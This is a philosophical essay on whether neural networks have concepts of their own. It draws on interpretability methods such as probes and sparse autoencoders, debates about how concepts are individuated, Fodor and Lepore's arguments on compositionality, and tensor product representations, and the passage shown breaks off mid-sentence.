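# Do neural networks have concepts of their own? Concept identity, compositionality and the testing of interpretability claims

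## What does it mean to say that a model has its own concepts?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic with numbers learned in training. The people who build a network choose how it learns, but they have to find out afterwards what it learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by examining the layers. They usually describe their results in ordinary words, saying for example that one part of the network represents cats and another represents deception. Such descriptions assume that the network divides up the world roughly as people do. But a network could sort its inputs into categories that no human language has a word for, and still combine those categories in an orderly way. Whether that happens, and whether anybody could show it, depends on what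 counts as a concept and on when two concepts count as the same one.

### How researchers read a network's internal states

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is the output of one neuron. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, but many neurons do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

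Researchers have therefore shifted their attention from neurons to features. A feature is a direction, region or other structure in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors) that researchers propose as a unit of representation. Directions are the usual choice. If $h$ is the activation vector and $\phi$ a direction, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should strengthen whatever $\phi$ represents. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

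A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a labelled property from a network's activation vectors. To look for cats, researchers collect the vectors that pictures of cats and other pictures produce at one layer, then train the probe to separate the two groups. If it succeeds, information about cats is available at that layer, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the network's internal state and observe its behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes such a test by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello. Their probe could detect from the activations whether a black tile lay on square e4. When they altered the activations to match a white tile there, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

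Someone has to supply the labels for a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, the dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } \alpha_i = 0.$$

The dictionary can hold far more directions than $h$ has numbers. This is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks pack in extra features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the largest SAE had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text about and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. Just under half of the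 units seemed interpretable when Claude itself was used to interpret them. The others might be noise, or they might mark distinctions that nobody has a word for, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

### Carrier and content

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from the field's founding papers. In a 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues described features as connected by weights, which places features inside the network. The same paper described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which places them in the image. Philosophers avoid this ambiguity by distinguishing a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the representation is about. The lines on a map are a vehicle whose content is the territory. In Claude's case,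 the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content, if the researchers are right, is the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers could be wrong about which concepts a model has even if their label for a feature fits every example. Anthropic's researchers found a "sycophancy" feature that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a disposition of the model rather than something it represents.

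With carrier and content apart, the question whether two networks have the same concepts breaks up into three.

Two networks are unlikely to have the same numbers in their internal states. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in this stream singles out individual axes. One could therefore rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the weights to compensate, which would produce a second network with different internal numbers but the same outputs.

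Two networks can be compared by how they arrange inputs. The rotated network arranges them exactly as the original does, with cats close to dogs and far from lorries, because rotation preserves distances. Networks trained separately will agree only partly, and even when their overall similarity score is high, one can still have concepts that the other lacks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) distinguishes measures that compare whole representation spaces from comparisons of single concepts, which can identify what two models share and where they differ.

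Representations in two models can have the same structure without meaning the same thing, just as two charts can have the same shape but show different islands. Shared structure is a similarity between vehicles, the states that carry meaning, and something further has to connect those vehicles to what they are about. Philosophers call the difficulty of making that connection the symbol grounding problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study that moves activation states between language models, uses both the distinction between vehicle and meaning and the symbol grounding problem to limit its causal claim. If a state from one model has an effect in another, that is evidence about vehicles, and a claim about shared meaning needs a further argument.

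Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study a related question about procedure. They ask whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a short algorithmic account of how they do a task, and try to answer without first writing the account down. Two networks might apply the same procedure to different concepts, so showing that they share an interpretation would not by itself answer any of the other three questions.

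### Four rules for when two concepts are the same

In philosophy, a rule of concept individuation is a criterion for when two representations count as the same concept. Suppose one network learned from photographs and another from text, and each has a direction that researchers label "cat". We would need such a rule to decide whether the two networks share the concept.

Under one rule, two concepts are the same if they apply to the same things. Research on labelling neurons in image classifiers uses this rule in practice. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a concept as a function $c(x)$ that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present, then scores a neuron $f$ against that function, for instance by accuracy, $\mathbb{P}(f(x) = c(x))$. By this rule, two networks share a concept when their functions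 agree on every possible input. But nobody can test every input, and a concept of cats and a concept of small furry pets might agree on every picture in the test set.

The rule also treats distinct concepts as one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on concepts, gives the classic example of Babylonian astronomers, who had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to the same planet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (2004) objected more fundamentally to psychologists' routine assumption that having the concept C means being able to tell Cs from other things. He held that it means being able to think about Cs. If he was right, a successful cat probe shows only that cats and non-cats produce separable activations, and the probe itself does part of the sorting.

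A second family of rules is based on the causal link between the concept and the world. In Fodor's own theory, a mental symbol means *dog* because it has a lawlike connection to dogs. In other versions, the meaning of a mental state depends on what evolution or learning shaped it to respond to. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates the idea. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemistry, XYZ. A person there who is internally just like someone on Earth has thoughts about XYZ where the person on Earth has thoughts about H₂O.

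Under this rule, two networks with very different internals can share the concept of a cat, provided that both connect to cats in the right way. The rule also allows networks with identical internals to have different concepts if they came from different worlds. A text-trained network is a hard case because its only contact with cats is through writing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this "text-bound nature" as the primary obstacle to saying that language models represent the world at all.

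Causation alone is also too permissive a test of representation. If a state represents whatever activates it, then a cat direction that a fox activates at dusk represents cats-or-foxes-at-dusk, and the network can never be mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes to solve this by considering what the wider system is set up to do with the state. Chalmers sorts theories of content by the same two ingredients, information (what causes the state) and use (what the state causes). Information works well for perception but badly for concepts like addition or democracy. Use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. Probes provide evidence about information and interventions provide evidence about use, so under most current theories, either one alone is incomplete evidence of what a state represents.

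A third rule identifies a concept by its inferential role. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* uses the example of someone who is disposed to infer that a thing has a battery from the fact that it is a watch. Under this rule, such inferences make WATCH the concept it is. The inference to telling the time seems essential and the one to having a battery seems optional, but critics argue that there is no principled place to draw the line. If every inference counts, the result is holism, the view that any difference anywhere in a system of beliefs changes every concept in it. Two people would then share no concepts, and neither would one person at two ages. It would also follow, without any experiment, that two differently trained networks share none.

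Atomists such as Fodor avoid this problem by denying that any such links count. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defends a middle position, localism, on which a limited set of links counts and we identify them using psychology's best models of categorisation. On that view the two cat directions might well match, but someone would first have to establish which links form the core of the concept in each network.

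The remaining rule identifies a concept by its position in a similarity space. CAT, for example, is whatever is near DOG, a little further from HORSE and far from LORRY. Sameness is then a matter of degree, and two networks can share a concept even if they have no numerical values in common. Language models have renewed interest in this idea. They appear to represent words in a space that reflects which words occur together, and the Open Encyclopedia's entry suggests that their success makes it more plausible that language users broadly share sets of inferential roles, which could then individuate concepts. In some cases the space also mirrors structure outside language, such as the visual relations between colours. Paul Churchland defended a rule of this kind for brains and neural networks. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody can compare positions in two spaces without first knowing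 that their dimensions mean the same thing.

Two networks can meet one of these rules for sharing concepts and fail another, even when all the measurements are correct. A finding that two models "share concepts" is therefore incomplete without the rule used to reach it.

### Must others be able to share a concept?

Fodor held that any theory of concepts must allow people to share them. In his 1998 book he called concepts "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share", and this requirement is called publicity. The argument for it is that psychology and conversation both seem to need shared concepts. "Thirsty people look for water" is a psychological law about many people only if they all have the same concept of water.

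Under per-model individuation, what counts as one concept depends on the role that a representation plays inside a single model, whether or not humans or other models have the same concept.

Both positions allow that a model could have a concept that no human has yet. Publicity requires only that others can share a concept, not that they already do; nobody had the concept of a quark in 1900. A believer in publicity can therefore accept that a model has a new concept, so long as some human could in principle acquire it. The two positions disagree about whether one system could have a concept that no other system could share.

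Fodor's theory may not have met his own condition. He treated a concept as a pair of what it denotes and the type of mental symbol that carries it. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, asks what makes a symbol in one head the same type as a symbol in another. Physical likeness can't be the answer, since brains differ, and neither can functional role, because Fodor himself had argued that functional roles vary from person to person. Glock, in *Concepts*, makes a related objection to any theory that puts concepts in individual heads.

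Neural networks illustrate Aydede's point. Within one trained network, the same direction at the same layer is the same carrier each time the network runs, so Fodor's pairs are well defined. The axes of two different networks have no common orientation, so we can't say which carriers correspond until we choose a method of matching them. This is a practical reason to start by individuating concepts separately for each model, though it doesn't prove that models share nothing.

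Individuating concepts separately for each model still requires a rule for when the same concept is used in two sentences. Holism would also make this hard to determine if training continued between the two sentences. The result is hard to report too, because "the model represents X" needs something to put in place of X. Chalmers allows that a system might have thoughts that none of our sentences express, and suggests that we may need new notation to record them, even imperfectly.

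Two models can behave differently and still have the same concepts. The Open Encyclopedia separates a concept from a *conception*, the body of information that someone associates with it. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a faulty conception of arthritis, but his belief is still about arthritis. Likewise, two models could draw different conclusions about cats while both have the concept CAT.

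### Concepts that combine

A concept is of little use on its own. Chalmers observes that if *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Compositionality is the principle that governs such combinations. In its standard form for language, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The same principle applies to mental representations, with "content" in place of "meaning".

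Productivity and systematicity are the usual evidence that thought is compositional. Productivity is the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of new combinations of concepts. Systematicity means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, so anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Many theorists hold that a representation must recombine freely in this way to count as a concept. By this standard, a direction that a probe can read but that never combines with other representations would not be a concept.

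None of this specifies what the parts are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on compositionality notes that the principle allows "sleeps" to be treated as a single unit or split into "sleep" and the present tense. It seems that a network whose units match no human word could still be compositional, productive and systematic. But Fodor and Lepore argued that compositionality counts against the idea that concepts vary from mind to mind.

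### Definitions that no longer require a human name

Much interpretability research defines concepts in terms of a human observer. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that in work on labelling neurons, a concept is "usually" a text description that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes concept-based interpretability, a branch of the field that starts with a set of concepts the network might use and looks for components that seem to correspond to them. This approach can confirm or reject the proposed concepts, but it will not find one that nobody thought to propose.

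Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit" of information that one can recognise when it turns up again in another input or setting. They say it need not have a natural human description, and they count "machine-specific" concepts alongside familiar ones such as dogs and the colour red. A few paragraphs later, however, they revert to requiring human interpretability when they introduce a feature as "any model representation corresponding to a human-interpretable concept". Read strictly, this would mean that a machine-specific concept has no corresponding feature. Their formal definition of a feature fits their account of concepts better, because it drops that requirement and asks only that the structure predict the concept and causally affect its expression.

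The wider definition makes it harder to say when two features are the same concept. When every concept had a human label, two features could be counted as the same concept if both were labelled "cat". Unnamed concepts can't be matched this way, yet calling a concept "reusable" only makes sense if there is some way to tell that the same concept has appeared again. The methods for finding features don't provide one, since, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out, the same SAE can yield very different concepts from the same data when only the random starting point changes.

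The difficulty would shrink if all networks learned the same concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "Universality of Learned Concepts" for the hypothesis that all neural systems do so at sufficient scale, perhaps given a shared environment or task. But testing this hypothesis means comparing concepts across systems, which already requires a rule for deciding when two concepts are the same.

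## Does compositionality require different minds to share concepts?

Paul Churchland held that even if two minds never have exactly the same concepts, they might have similar ones, which seemed to him good enough for most purposes. This view would suit interpretability researchers, who can score how alike two networks are but have no agreed test for whether they have the same concept. Fodor and Lepore (1999) rejected it in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Besides objecting to how Churchland compared positions in two spaces, they argued that even a working measure of similarity would be of little use, because a theory of meaning needs sameness. Compositionality is central to their case for sameness, so the case appears to threaten the idea that each model could have concepts of its own.

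### Four things a theory of meaning should explain

Fodor and Lepore begin with satisfaction conditions, the conditions under which a word applies to something or a sentence is true. In their example, "Nixon is dead", a traditional theory assigns the man Nixon to the name and the property of being dead to the predicate, so the sentence is true exactly when Nixon is dead. A theory based on similarity would presumably assign the predicate a range of properties similar to being dead, including being in a coma on one's deathbed, but a man in a coma is not dead.

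A defender of similarity might settle for saying that "Nixon is dead" is roughly true if Nixon's state is similar to being dead. Fodor and Lepore reply that things are only ever similar in some respect. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

A theory of meaning should also account for compositionality. "Brown" has to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". Otherwise, knowing the word would not help anyone understand a new phrase that contains it.

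Fodor and Lepore also argue from translation. A good translation preserves meaning, and a translation manual must be finite even though a language has infinitely many sentences. The manual must therefore list counterparts for the basic words and give rules for translating everything speakers can build from them. This works only if both languages are compositional, so they conclude that a theory that can't handle compositionality can't handle translation either.

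The remaining task is to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Someone who wants P, and believes that P will not happen unless she brings about Q, will normally try to bring about Q. This explanation fails if what she wants is only similar to what her belief is about. Imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but wanting a diamond does not explain why someone would buy a stone she believes is an imitation. A good part of what minds are for is distinguishing situations that may be very similar, such as a landscape with a hungry tiger in it and one without.

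Fodor and Lepore guessed that none of this would persuade Churchland, who wanted to replace the traditional list of problems along with the traditional theory. They saw no reason to give up the old problems for new ones that nobody could yet name.

### Compositionality needs sameness within one system

The argument about compositionality uses two schemas, which Fodor and Lepore label S2 and S3. Both concern an expression $a$ that is a constituent of a larger expression $b$, as "leopard" is of "The leopard is on the mat". Write $P(a)$ for the parts of the meaning of $a$, counting the whole meaning as one of them, and $\sim$ for "is similar to". Then:

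$$\text{S2:}\quad \text{if } m \in P(a), \text{ then } m \in P(b)$$

$$\text{S3:}\quad \text{if } m \sim p \text{ for some } p \in P(a), \text{ then } m \sim q \text{ for some } q \in P(b)$$

S2 means that a word contributes its whole meaning to any larger expression it appears in. S3 is the same schema with similarity in place of identity, and Fodor and Lepore call it "surely false". In their example, "cat" resembles part of what "The leopard is on the mat" means, since cats and leopards are both felines. Part of what that sentence means also resembles part of what "The explosion caused a lot of damage" means, since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar in meaning to any part of the sentence about the explosion.

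The example isn't an instance of S3, because neither sentence is a constituent of the other. It shows instead that similarity is not transitive, since $x$ can be similar to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ without $x$ being similar to $z$. S3 in fact follows from S2. If $m$ is similar to $p$, and $p$ passes unchanged from $a$ into $b$, then $m$ is similar to something in $b$, namely $p$.

The argument can be repaired, because someone who applies similarity consistently cannot assume S2. On that view, a word contributes only something *similar* to its meaning to a larger expression. "Leopard" might contribute one thing on its own, something similar in a phrase, and something similar to that in a sentence. Since similarity isn't transitive, after a few steps the contribution could have nothing in common with the original meaning. A speaker could not work out the meaning of a new sentence from words whose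 contributions changed in this way.

So compositionality requires a part to have the same meaning from one use to another, but only within a single language. The expressions $a$ and $b$ both belong to that language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this explicit in its more careful statement of the principle, which concerns the structure and meaning that an expression has *in a language L*. If a network gives a direction the same content in every context, it satisfies S2, even if no other network has anything with that content.

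The argument about satisfaction conditions also concerns one system at a time, since a concept can apply to a definite set of things even if only one system has it. The two arguments work against the view that similarity can replace identity everywhere, even within a single mind. They do not affect per-model individuation, which keeps identity within each model and gives it up only between models.

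S2 is also stronger than the usual principle of compositionality. Pelletier, in *Holism and Compositionality*, distinguishes two versions of the principle. On the "building block" version, a whole contains only what its parts contain, perhaps in a new arrangement. On the "functional" version, which is standard in linguistics, the same parts combined in the same way must always give the same result, but the result may contain material found in none of the parts. S2 is close to the building-block version. The functional version is easier for a neural network to meet, since its layers transform their inputs rather than just rearrange them. But the functional version still requires each part to have constant content, because a function guarantees the same output only for the same input.

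The usual evidence for compositionality may support even less than the functional version. The thesis *On Compositionality* argues that productivity and systematicity show only that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are combined, not that it depends on nothing else.

### What per-model individuation gives up

Translation and the explanation of behaviour do involve more than one system, and here per-model individuation has a cost.

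Fodor and Lepore's argument shows that a finite translation manual is possible only if both languages are compositional, but not that they must have the same basic words. If a word in one language has no counterpart in the other, the manual might translate it with a phrase. Individuating concepts per model gives up the guarantee that a suitable phrase exists. For two arbitrary models there may be none, and then the best translation will be approximate.

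Combining approximate translations of words does not always produce an approximate translation of a sentence. Suppose that each step of combination can multiply the difference between two constituents by at most $k$. If two basic parts differ by $\varepsilon$, and everything else matches, the difference after $n$ steps is at most $k^n\varepsilon$. If $k = 1.5$, the difference can grow about 58-fold in ten steps, but if $k$ is at or below 1, it cannot grow. So sentence translations can remain approximately correct if the rules of combination don't amplify differences too much, a possibility Fodor and Lepore do not consider. But the calculation assumes a common scale for measuring differences between two systems, and Fodor and Lepore deny that Churchland has one.

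The explanatory schema about wanting P and believing that P depends on Q does not require different agents to share concepts. Both occurrences of P belong to the same agent, so the schema can hold of every agent in terms of that agent's own concepts. Generalisations about a particular content, such as the law that thirsty people look for water, do require shared concepts. "Language models that represent a request as harmful tend to refuse it" would be a law about many models only if they shared the concept of harm. Otherwise, it would be a collection of separate facts about separate models.

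The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains that disagreement is also at risk. If one person accepts a sentence and another rejects it, but they mean different things by it, they have not disagreed.

Ned Block and others divide meaning into a "narrow" part, which depends on a representation's role inside the head, and a "wide" part, which concerns what it refers to. Two people with different narrow meanings can then still disagree, because their sentences have the same truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore objected that nothing connects the two parts, and asked why something could not have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four.

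Akeel Bilgrami argues that only the beliefs relevant in a given context matter. Two people may have many different beliefs about sugar, but when one offers the other sugar for coffee, only a few matter, such as that sugar is sweet, and they probably share those. This idea is harder to apply to a disagreement, where the belief that matters is by definition one they do not share.

Both proposals describe ways two systems might have enough in common for a given purpose, but neither establishes that different minds generally share concepts. Someone would still have to show that a particular pair of models has enough in common.

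### Whether a holist can accept compositionality

Holism implies that, in practice, different minds have no concepts in common. So if a holist can consistently accept compositionality, compositionality does not require shared concepts.

Fodor and Lepore argued in 1991 that a holist can't hold that meaning is compositional. In the Encyclopedia's version of the argument, one can usually infer that something weighs less than three ounces from "is a pet fish", but not from "is a pet", "is a fish", or the two together. So if the meaning of an expression includes every inference people draw with it, the meaning of "pet fish" contains something its parts don't supply.

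Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replied that inferences hold between sentences, so we have to construct a word's inferential role from the sentences that contain it. The role of "snake" therefore already includes the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous", in the form "dangerous if rattling". The parts do fix the meaning of the whole, because each of them contains information about all the others. Block calls this "hyper-compositionality" and insists that it is genuine compositionality in an extreme form.

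On Block's account, however, compositionality is trivial, because the entry for each word works like a lookup table. One can find the meaning of a sentence by searching the entry for any word in it until the sentence turns up. Block distinguishes *semantic* compositionality, which requires only that a function from parts to wholes exists, from *psychosemantic* compositionality, which concerns how a person represents the meanings of words and uses them to form the meanings of sentences. He says that explaining productivity and systematicity requires psychosemantic compositionality, and that a holistic theory does not provide it on its own.

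*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* answers examples like pet fish differently, arguing that compositionality is about whether concepts *can* combine without adding anything new, not whether they always do. People may know extra things about pet fish and still be able to form the bare combination of PET and FISH.

Pagin (1997) addresses this question most directly in *Is Compositionality Compatible with Holism*. He considers three apparent conflicts between compositionality and holism and argues that each has an acceptable solution. The first is that compositionality seems to require simple expressions to get their meanings before complex ones do, while holism has all expressions get their meanings together. The second is about whether people can communicate if meanings depend on a whole system, and the third is about how anyone could learn a language or understand a new sentence.

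*Semantic Holism in Scientific Language* (Andreas, 2012) describes one of Pagin's solutions to the problem of order. A whole network of relations fixes the meanings of the simple expressions together, and those meanings then fix the meanings of complex expressions in the ordinary way. Pagin illustrates this with an abstract function that maps inferential roles to meanings. Andreas gives a more concrete example from physics, the ideal gas law, which links pressure, volume and temperature. Nobody can assign values to one of these terms without regard to the others, but once we have an admissible set of values for all three, we can work out whether a further sentence about a gas is true from the sentence's parts.

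Andreas finds an exception to compositionality in the sentences that give terms their meaning. For example, physicists once used the convention that successive swings of a pendulum take equal time. Before they adopted a convention like this, "equal time" had no definite meaning, so its meaning could not have determined whether the convention was true.

Pelletier resists the reconciliation. He wants to know why theorists of language have taken the two views to be opposed, so he counts it against a reading if it makes them compatible. He thinks the views conflict over the direction of explanation. A compositionalist explains the sentence by its words, while a holist explains the words by the whole language. In an example he takes from Ferdinand de Saussure, English has both "sheep" and "mutton", while the French "mouton" covers the animal and its meat, so the value of "sheep" depends on there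 being another word for the meat. Pelletier concedes that a holist could combine such words by fully compositional rules. But a speaker would still have to understand the entire language to understand one sentence.

This seems a serious objection to holism about human languages, which children learn piece by piece. It has less force against holism about a trained network. Training adjusts the network's weights together, and the finished network then processes each input with the same weights. That resembles Pagin's picture, in which the parts get their content together and combine afterwards. Pelletier's objection also does not involve a second speaker. Even if a holistic system were hard to explain or learn, its concepts could combine without another system sharing them.

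### Two models that divide four objects differently

A small example that doesn't rely on holism shows how two models can both be compositional without sharing all their concepts. The example has four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Model A represents each object by the pair $(c, s)$, where $c$ is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and $s$ is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. Model B represents each object by the pair $(c, m)$, where $m$ is 1 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two.

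| Object | Model A: $(c, s)$ | Model B: $(c, m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In both models, each object has its own pair, and every possible pair names an object. The rule of combination is also the same: a pair applies to whatever both of its parts apply to. In model B, for example, $c = 0$ applies to the two red objects, and $m = 1$ applies to the red square and the blue circle. Only the red square is in both sets:

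$$\{\text{red circle}, \text{red square}\} \cap \{\text{red square}, \text{blue circle}\} = \{\text{red square}\}$$

Each part applies to the same two objects whatever we combine it with, so S2 holds in B as it does in A. B is also systematic, because either value of $c$ combines with either value of $m$.

Yet B has no part for shape. None of the four values $c = 0$, $c = 1$, $m = 0$ and $m = 1$ applies to just the two circles or just the two squares. B still contains information about shape, since an object is a square exactly when $c$ and $m$ differ, but extracting it requires both numbers. A linear probe trained on B's two numbers could sort at most three of the four objects correctly by shape, while one trained on A's numbers could sort all four using $s$ alone.

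Both $m = 1$ and $s = 1$ have a constant meaning in the sense that each always applies to the same two objects. The meaning of $m = 1$ seems to change only when it is described in A's vocabulary, where it means "square" beside red and "circle" beside blue. In B's vocabulary, $s = 1$ seems to change instead, because it means $m = 1$ beside red and $m = 0$ beside blue. There are exactly three ways to split four objects into two pairs, here by colour, by shape and by $m$. Any two of these splits identify every object, and compositionality gives no reason to prefer one choice of two splits over another.

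An exact translation between the two models' codes also exists. It keeps the first number of A's code and replaces the second with 1 if the two numbers differ and 0 if they match, which gives B's code. The same rule turns B's code back into A's. A finite translation manual can therefore preserve what every complete representation refers to, even though A's $s$ has no counterpart among B's parts.

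An experimenter could easily miss the difference. Changing the second number has the same effect in both models: a red circle becomes a red square, and a blue square becomes a blue circle. Someone who tried only this would conclude that both models have a part for shape. Changing the first number turns a red circle into a blue circle in A but a blue square in B. Comparing the two codes on red objects alone would also miss the difference, because $m$ and $s$ are equal whenever the object is red.

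### Grue, and the choice of parts

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate that works like $m$. His predicate, "grue", applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they make different predictions about unexamined emeralds.

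Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since "green" can be defined that way too. He added the word "bleen", which applies to things examined before the time if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before the time, and otherwise bleen", and could complain that "green" was the artificial word. The relation between $s$ and $m$ is symmetric in the same way, with colour in place of time.

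The difference between A and B would matter most for prediction, which was the subject of Goodman's puzzle. Suppose that both models learn that red squares are heavy and red circles are light, and that each extends this to blue objects using whichever single part fits what it has learned. A will predict that blue squares are heavy, because $s = 1$ went with being heavy. B will predict that blue circles are heavy, because they have $m = 1$. Both models are compositional and had the same evidence, but they disagree about every blue object.

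Goodman thought we should prefer "entrenched" predicates, those with a good record of use in past predictions. This criterion doesn't involve compositionality, and "grue" combines with "emerald" as readily as "green" does.

Fodor and Lepore came close to this point. They asked Churchland why we should locate the concept of an apple in a space of colours, where typical apples are red, rather than the concept of red in a space of fruits, where typical red is the red of an apple. They added that traditional theories face the same question, such as whether to define "mother of" in terms of "parent of" or the reverse. They raised it as a difficulty about similarity, but it applies equally to compositionality, which also needs a starting list of parts.

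The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on compositionality uses road signs to show that we can ask whether a system is compositional only after we have decided what its parts are, such as an arrow, a red circle and a diagonal bar. We also can't choose the parts freely. Pelletier notes that if a theorist may change the structure of sentences at will, even a non-compositional language can be made compositional without changing what any sentence means. He therefore asks for evidence for the structure that doesn't come from the wish to save compositionality. Linguists have tests that provide such evidence. For example, the last three words of "The boy believed the book fell" can move to the front, which is evidence that they form a unit.

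Model B is fully compositional relative to $c$ and $m$, but not at all relative to colour and shape. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the parts must be colour and shape would read B's second number as shape, find that it was right for red objects and wrong for blue ones, and conclude that its content changed with context.

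## What must a network's representations look like for concepts to combine?

Models A and B show that compositionality leaves open which parts a system has, but it still requires parts. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not have them. Their paper, *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, contrasted networks with classical systems, which manipulate symbols by rule as a computer program does. In a classical system, the symbol for "A and B" contains the symbols for A and for B, and a rule can extract A whatever A is. In a network, as they saw it, units with content only activate one another, which does not explain why anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) draws two requirements from this argument. Representations must be built out of parts, and operations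 must be sensitive to how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could meet both requirements by implementing a classical system, but they thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the underlying machinery.

### Adding vectors and binding them to roles

The simplest way to build an activation vector out of parts is to give each part its own vector and add them up. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the sentence "dogs jump". If the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), the vector for the sentence is (2.6, 1.5). Each word contributes the same vector to every sentence it appears in, as Fodor and Lepore's schema S2 requires. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the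 same vector.

A network that tells these two sentences apart must record which animal does the chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. Every filler and every role has a vector. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. The sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

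Suppose that *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1), *subject* is (1, 1) and *object* is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

while "dogs chase cats" becomes

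$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tables differ, and one can recover the words from them. Multiplying the first table by the subject vector gives (2, 4), and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector, gives (1, 2), which is *cats*. The same steps with the object vector give *dogs*. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. A slightly more general procedure is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

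We wouldn't expect a trained network to lay its numbers out in such a table, so McCoy and colleagues allow a fixed matrix $W$ to stretch and rotate the result and a fixed vector $b$ to shift it. The representation is then $W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$, where $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role and $\otimes$ is the multiplication above. The numbers may look like noise to a human reader, but the structure is intact. Because the representation is still built from a sum, now of filler-role pairs, replacing *cats* with *birds* as the subject changes the vector by the same amount whatever the object is.

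In 2019 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed a way to measure how close a representation comes to being built from parts, in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. His measure, tree reconstruction error, starts with a tree $D(x)$ for each input $x$ that states which parts the input has and how they group together. The experimenter also chooses an operation for combining two vectors, such as addition. A computer then searches for the part vectors $\eta$ that, combined according to the trees, come closest to the network's actual vectors $f(x)$:

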